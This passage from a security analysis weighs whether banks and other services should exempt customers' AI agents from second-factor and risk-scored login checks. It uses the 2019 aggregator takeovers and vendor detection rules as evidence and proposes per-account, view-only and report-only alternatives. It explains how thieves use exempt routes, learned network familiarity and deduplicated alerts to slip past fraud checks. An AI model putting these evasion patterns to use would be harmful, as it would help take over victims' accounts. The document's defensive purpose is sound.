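Some attackers disguised themselves to fit the exemption. Okta's *Just How Risky is Legacy Authentication?* describes an April 2021 US government warning about Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had targeted Microsoft 365 accounts with legacy authentication since at least 2018. According to the FBI, the attackers faked user-agent strings to look like old versions of Apple's mail program and Outlook. A service that exempted agents based on the names they declare could be fooled the same way.

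Signed requests would make it harder for a thief to pose as an agent. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) predicts that signing will work roughly as email authentication did, which made senders verifiable and reduced some kinds of abuse but moved spam and phishing elsewhere instead of ending them. Thieves may get around agent signing quite easily, because a thief who becomes a customer of the agent provider gets genuine signatures.

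The best objection is that using an AI agent is a poor way to steal accounts in bulk. The agent's provider knows its customer, may have their card details, and could notice one customer logging in to dozens of other people's bank accounts. An attacker with a million leaked passwords to test would probably use another method. The objection is weaker for a more dangerous thief, who has already found a working password and needs only one login.

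The Gulf News report on American banks includes no confirmed customer losses, but those banks were mostly blocking agents, so a thief had little to gain by using one. The report is therefore weak evidence that exemptions are safe.

### Stolen bank passwords and account aggregators

The closest precedent is account aggregators, services such as Mint, Plaid and Yodlee that collect a person's balances and transactions from several banks. In 2019 the major aggregators, or the apps that used them, mostly stored customers' bank passwords and used them to log in regularly. Like cloud agents, they acted for a customer from a company's servers.

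Many banks exempted account aggregators such as Yodlee from the second factor. In August 2019, KrebsOnSecurity quoted Brian Costello, a vice president at Yodlee, who said the company had become "something of a known quantity with the banks" and had arranged for many of them to turn the second factor off. Many were "substituting coming from a Yodlee IP or agent as a factor", where "agent" meant Yodlee's own software, not an AI agent. These banks treated a login from Yodlee's network as evidence that the customer had asked for it.

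Krebs reported that thieves exploited this by trying leaked passwords on banks' websites, then entering the ones that worked into apps connected to an aggregator. Where the bank had waived the second factor, they could see the victim's balance and recent transactions with only a username and password, and so decide whose account was worth further effort. Alex Holden, whose company monitors criminal forums, said thieves there also sold this information cheaply to others who specialised in emptying accounts.

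A second article, from November, describes actual takeovers. The chief security officer of an American credit union told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that intruders had got into several dozen customers' accounts in a week. The logins appeared to be automated, and during several 12-hour periods the intruders entered a new account every five to ten minutes. In many cases the aggregator hadn't passed on the credit union's request for a second factor. NCR, which ran the online banking platform, temporarily blocked Mint and QuickBooks Online, both owned by Intuit.

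The account supports the first two premises, though it has gaps. The anonymous officer said the intruders were sometimes asked for a second factor, but couldn't explain why. NCR said it was investigating a report about a single user and one product, and restored access after containing the incident. Intuit said there was no sign of a breach in its systems. That fits the officer's story, because thieves with the right passwords wouldn't have needed to breach them. Krebs thought the victims had reused passwords from other sites that attackers had already broken into.

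That September, Kenneth Blanco, the director of the US Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, made a broader claim. According to ABA Banking Journal, he said that criminals in some cases appeared to be using aggregators for account takeovers and fraudulent transfers, which distanced them from the usual fraud detection. FinCEN was receiving about 5,000 account takeover reports a month, but the article gives no figure for how many involved an aggregator.

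Aggregators disputed this. American Banker's *Data aggregators push back against notion they have a fraud problem* notes that Blanco cited no evidence. Steve Boms, who ran a trade association that included aggregators, said they noticed thieves testing stolen passwords and warned the banks. At least one aggregator required its own second factor if a bank didn't. The point is fair, although these companies had an obvious interest in making it. An aggregator sees logins to many banks at once, so it can spot a pattern that no single bank would, and the provider of an AI agent is in much the same position.

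The precedent shows that thieves will use a trusted intermediary to avoid a second factor, but not how many takeovers the exemption added. The thieves already had working passwords, and without the exemption they might have tricked some victims into giving them the code.

### What the service loses when an alert disappears

An exemption can hide an intruder only from the checks it turns off. OpenAI says that allowlisting its cloud browser preserves a site's existing security controls, which is true if the site changes only its bot filter and still scores the login. The concern that exemptions hide takeovers is much stronger when a site exempts agents from the login check itself.

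Even there, the alert may be weak evidence of a takeover. In the invented example, an alert is 80 times as likely for an intruder as for a person (80% against 1%), but only 1.33 times as likely for an intruder as for a customer's agent (80% against 60%). Suppose 60 intruders use the same route as the 50,000 agents. About 1 in 834 logins on that route is then a takeover, compared with 1 in 626 of the logins that trigger an alert. With only 5 intruders, the share rises from about 1 in 10,000 of all logins to 1 in 7,500 of those that trigger an alert.

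A service could do nearly as well without a risk score. If it checked a random 60% of the logins on the agents' route, it would flag 36 of the 60 intruders on average. Using the score, it flags 48 with about the same number of alerts.

This matters most when people investigate the alerts. Suppose the service's analysts can read 5,000 alerts a day and choose them at random.

| | Takeovers with an alert | Takeovers the analysts find |
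|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 80 | About 10 |
| Agents exempt, 5 intruders use the exempt route | 76 | About 40 |
| Agents exempt, 60 intruders use the exempt route | 32 | About 17 |

Here the exemption helps even in the bad case. Without it, analysts miss most real takeovers anyway because they never get to those alerts among the false ones. Real analysts would not choose alerts at random, and a good ranking would narrow the gap. But the example shows that the second premise can fail in practice when analysts don't have time to act on the alerts.

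The argument against exempting agents is that many alerts lead to a step-up check instead of an analyst's review. The alert then only determines who must enter a code, and the code distinguishes the owner from a thief. In the example, exempting agents would let in the 48 intruders who triggered alerts on the agents' route. If every alert instead required a code that the intruders couldn't obtain, the service would stop all 48, even though 625 of every 626 alerts on that route were false.

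There is good evidence that a second factor stops most attackers. Microsoft's *One simple action you can take* (2019) reports that it blocks over 99.9% of attacks on accounts. That figure includes many automated attempts with common or leaked passwords, so it probably overstates the protection against a thief who tricks the owner into passing on the code.

Agents could make that trick easier. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines "consent fatigue" as the risk that people who get too many requests from fast-working agents start approving them by reflex. This fatigue could cancel out the benefit of the check. If it led 5% of victims to approve a thief's request, the service would stop 76 intruders a day instead of 80, the same number as if it exempted agents and 5 intruders used the exemption. If 60 intruders used the exemption, 60% of victims would have to approve a thief's request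 before the exemption stopped as many intruders as the check. Nobody seems to have measured how common consent fatigue is among people who use agents.

So the second premise is strong where an alert automatically sends a code to the owner's phone, but weak where the alert joins a long queue. A service that exempts agents from the queue but still asks for the code would keep most of the protection.

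### Can other checks make up the loss?

*Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, guidance from the FFIEC, the council that coordinates American bank regulators, recommends layered security, meaning several controls that compensate for each other's weaknesses. Its examples include limits on transaction size. It also suggests that a bank compare the controls on an aggregator's access with those on customers who log in directly. That comparison would have exposed the missing second factor in 2019.

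The share of intruders that a later check must catch again depends on how many use the exempt route. If 60 of the 100 use it, 68 get past the login check, and the later check has to catch 48 of those, or about 71%, to bring the total caught back to 80. If only 5 use it, 24 get past, and the later check has to catch 4, or about 17%.

Checks on behaviour, like the login check, will struggle to tell a person's agent from an attacker who acts the same way. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) demonstrates the problem on company computers. It paired an AI agent with a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that ran the same script in the same way and differed only in which remote service it contacted. Rules based on behaviour alone had to flag both or neither. The study's own detector could tell them apart because it also checked whether the program was connected to an AI provider's address.

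That solution wouldn't work for a bank trying to tell its customer's agent from a thief's, since the customer and the thief could be using the same provider. The study similarly concludes that, for agents in general, behaviour doesn't reveal whether someone has authorised the tool, which is what matters.

Monitoring after login is more promising when it looks at what the agent does with the account. BioCatch's new product monitors the whole session and is meant to identify agents before any money moves, according to The Paypers' *BioCatch launches AiRE to detect AI agents*. A bank could let an agent log in without a code and then question an unusual payment. BioCatch hasn't said how many takeovers the product catches. Close to half of the agent activity the company detected was at account opening, where there is no account to take over, so only part of its experience with agents may be relevant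 to stolen accounts.

The payment confirmation described earlier, in the bank's own app, doesn't depend on recognising anyone's agent, so it should make up for much of the lost protection for payments. But it doesn't stop an intruder who only wants to read someone's messages, medical records or transactions, and most websites have no obvious action, like a payment, to ask the user to confirm.

The third premise therefore varies most between services. It may well be false for a bank with good payment checks, but it is probably true for an email provider, where most of the damage comes from reading the account.

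### Exemptions that nobody announced

A service can exempt an agent unintentionally. If its risk score is trained on the agent's approved logins, a thief's logins through the same provider's agent will also start to look normal, as described in the section on device fingerprints. Logins by thieves who use no agent can start to look normal too.

In the first section's invented example, 1% of all logins came from the agent's network, which multiplied the score by 10 while it was new to the account. Once that network makes up 30% of the account's history, the factor becomes

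1% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.03

The network used to multiply a login's suspicion score by 10 and now divides it by 30, for every login from that network, including a thief's. A browser new to the account multiplies the score by 4, so a thief on the same network with an unfamiliar browser would score about 0.13, down from 40. If the system asks for a code only above a threshold of 1, the thief gets in without one.

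With the new browser's factor of 4, the score falls below 1 once the network makes up more than 4% of the history. For someone with twelve logins on file, a single login by the agent is 8% of the history, which is already past that threshold.

The owner approved only one login by one agent when they entered the code, but the service now scores the whole network as familiar. The model that Wiefling and colleagues ran on Telenor's login records gave a weight of 0.6 to the exact address, 0.3 to the network's operator and 0.1 to the country. Under that model, a thief on the same network with a different address would have gained a little less. But that protection is weak for cloud agents whose addresses keep changing, since the owner's agent wouldn't match on the exact address either.

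Once enough employees sign in from an agent's location, Microsoft's atypical-travel detection could learn to exempt that location even for colleagues who have never used an agent.

Learned exemptions are harder to manage than listed ones because an administrator who reviews the allowlist won't find them, and there may be no record of when a network became familiar. The cookies and separate agent identities described earlier are better ways to limit what the service learns than turning off learning, which would make the owner's agent face a check at every login.

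### What Elastic and Datadog leave out

Security companies already make exceptions to their impossible-travel rules, mostly to avoid false alarms from VPNs and remote desktops. Elastic warns against excluding all cloud networks from its rule for Microsoft Entra ID, because this "would also suppress adversary sign-ins from rented compute". It suggests excluding only the network that an organisation's employees use.

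That is a considerable improvement, but the exception may still be broader than it sounds. Elastic identifies a network by its operator's autonomous system number, and a large cloud company can have thousands of customers behind one number. An employer that excluded the number because its staff use remote desktops there would also exclude an attacker who rented a machine on the same network. If the employer has its own address range, it could avoid this by excluding only that range.

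False alarms can also hide a takeover without any exemption. Elastic's rule, for example, raises at most one alert per user in 30 minutes. If an agent's login sets off an alert at 9:10 and a thief signs in to the same account at 9:25, the second login may not set off another. An analyst who follows Elastic's guide and lists all the sign-ins from that period should still find the thief's login, but an analyst who sees the agent's name and closes the alert will miss it.

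Datadog took a narrower approach in its rule for the password manager 1Password. Since 15 September 2025, the rule has excluded logins from corporate VPNs and from 1Password service accounts, which belong to software instead of people. Both exclusions are fairly sensible, because only people with access to a company's VPN can normally connect through it, and a service account has no owner whose travel the rule could measure. But the rule would miss an intruder who gained access to either, and Datadog doesn't say how many alerts the change removed or whether any of them came from real takeovers.

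These exclusions don't justify a similar one for a consumer agent, because anyone who signs up can use a cloud agent's network, while a company decides who can use its VPN.

### Narrower exemptions

The alternatives differ in whom they let past the login check. Each thief in the table already has either the owner's password or access to a browser where the owner is logged in.

| What the service exempts | Thief on a rented machine | Thief with the same provider's agent | Thief who has taken over the owner's agent account |
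|---|---|---|---|
| All cloud networks | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| One provider's agents | Checked | Exempt | Exempt |
| One customer's agent, on one account | Checked | Checked | Exempt |
| One provider's agents, for viewing only | Checked | Exempt for viewing, checked for payments | Exempt for viewing, checked for payments |

Exempting one provider is much safer than exempting every cloud network, as long as the service verifies signatures and doesn't rely on the agent's name. The safety of the exemption still depends on how well the provider keeps out thieves. A service could reasonably ask the provider how it detects a customer logging in to other people's accounts, and withdraw the exemption if takeovers through the provider's agents increase.

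The per-account exemption looks best for most services. Feedzai describes a similar approach. According to The Paypers' *Feedzai expands Digital Trust for AI agent detection*, banks that use its product can trust a returning pair of user and agent instead of challenging it at every login. The owner would then need to enter a code only at the agent's first login.

In the invented example, asking for a code only at an agent's first login on an account could beat both of the other options. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 agent logins each day are first logins. False alarms would fall to about 10,500. If the 60 intruders on the agents' route all used their own agents, which would be new to the accounts, they would all be asked for a code. With the 32 caught elsewhere, the service would catch 92 of the 100 intruders, compared with 80 when it had no exemption. If 10 of the 60 had taken over the owner's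 agent account instead, it would catch 82.

Those results assume that the service can reliably recognise one customer's agent, for example by a cookie or a hashed user ID, and that thieves can't get the code. A thief who got the code once would have their own agent marked as trusted, and the exemption would then protect the thief. Elastic similarly warns that permissions a user grants to an application survive a password reset unless someone revokes them. A service should therefore cancel every agent's exemption when the owner resets the password, and let exemptions expire after a month or so even if nothing seems wrong.

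Customers need a way to cancel an exemption too. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) advises banks to have staff record the agent's name and provider when a customer reports a problem, and to consider offering to replace the customer's credentials and reset their registered devices on request. It also says that "fake agent" phishing campaigns against shops and payment systems are already under way, so some customers will approve a fake agent.

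Another way to limit the damage is to exempt agents when they view accounts but not when they make payments. The read-only data connections that JPMorgan and Citi still allow follow the same approach as the US consumer finance regulator's 2024 rule on sharing bank data. A court has stopped enforcement of that rule, and in August 2026 the regulator sent a revised proposal for government review. One open question is who counts as a customer's authorised representative, which could decide whether an AI agent has a right to the data.

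The aggregator cases show that a view-only connection can help a thief move money through other services, even though it can't move money itself. KrebsOnSecurity's August article describes how PayPal, Zelle and similar services let customers link a bank account by confirming the amounts of a few tiny deposits. A thief who can only see recent transactions can read those amounts and link the victim's account to one the thief controls. The thief can also use balances and transactions to make a phishing message more convincing.

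Banks could reduce this risk by leaving small verification deposits out of the data that exempt agents see. They could also ask for a code the first time an agent views an account and waive it on later visits, which combines the per-account and view-only exemptions. Aggregators were moving in this direction in 2019, when Don Cardinal, who led an industry group working on a common standard, told KrebsOnSecurity that customers would log in on the bank's own site before the aggregator received a token. The bank would then run its fraud checks directly on customers when they approved access.

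A service that isn't sure whether an exemption is safe can test it first. Microsoft's *Block legacy authentication* recommends that administrators start a new access rule in "report-only" mode, which records what the rule would have done without enforcing it. To test an exemption for agents, the service could keep the check on, record which alerts the exemption would have removed, and later count how many of those logins were takeovers. If the share is closer to 5 in 100 than to 60 in 100, a provider-wide exemption may be acceptable. The count would be a minimum, because thieves have little reason to use the agents' route until the exemption exists. The service would therefore have to keep recording the alerts after it stopped acting on them.
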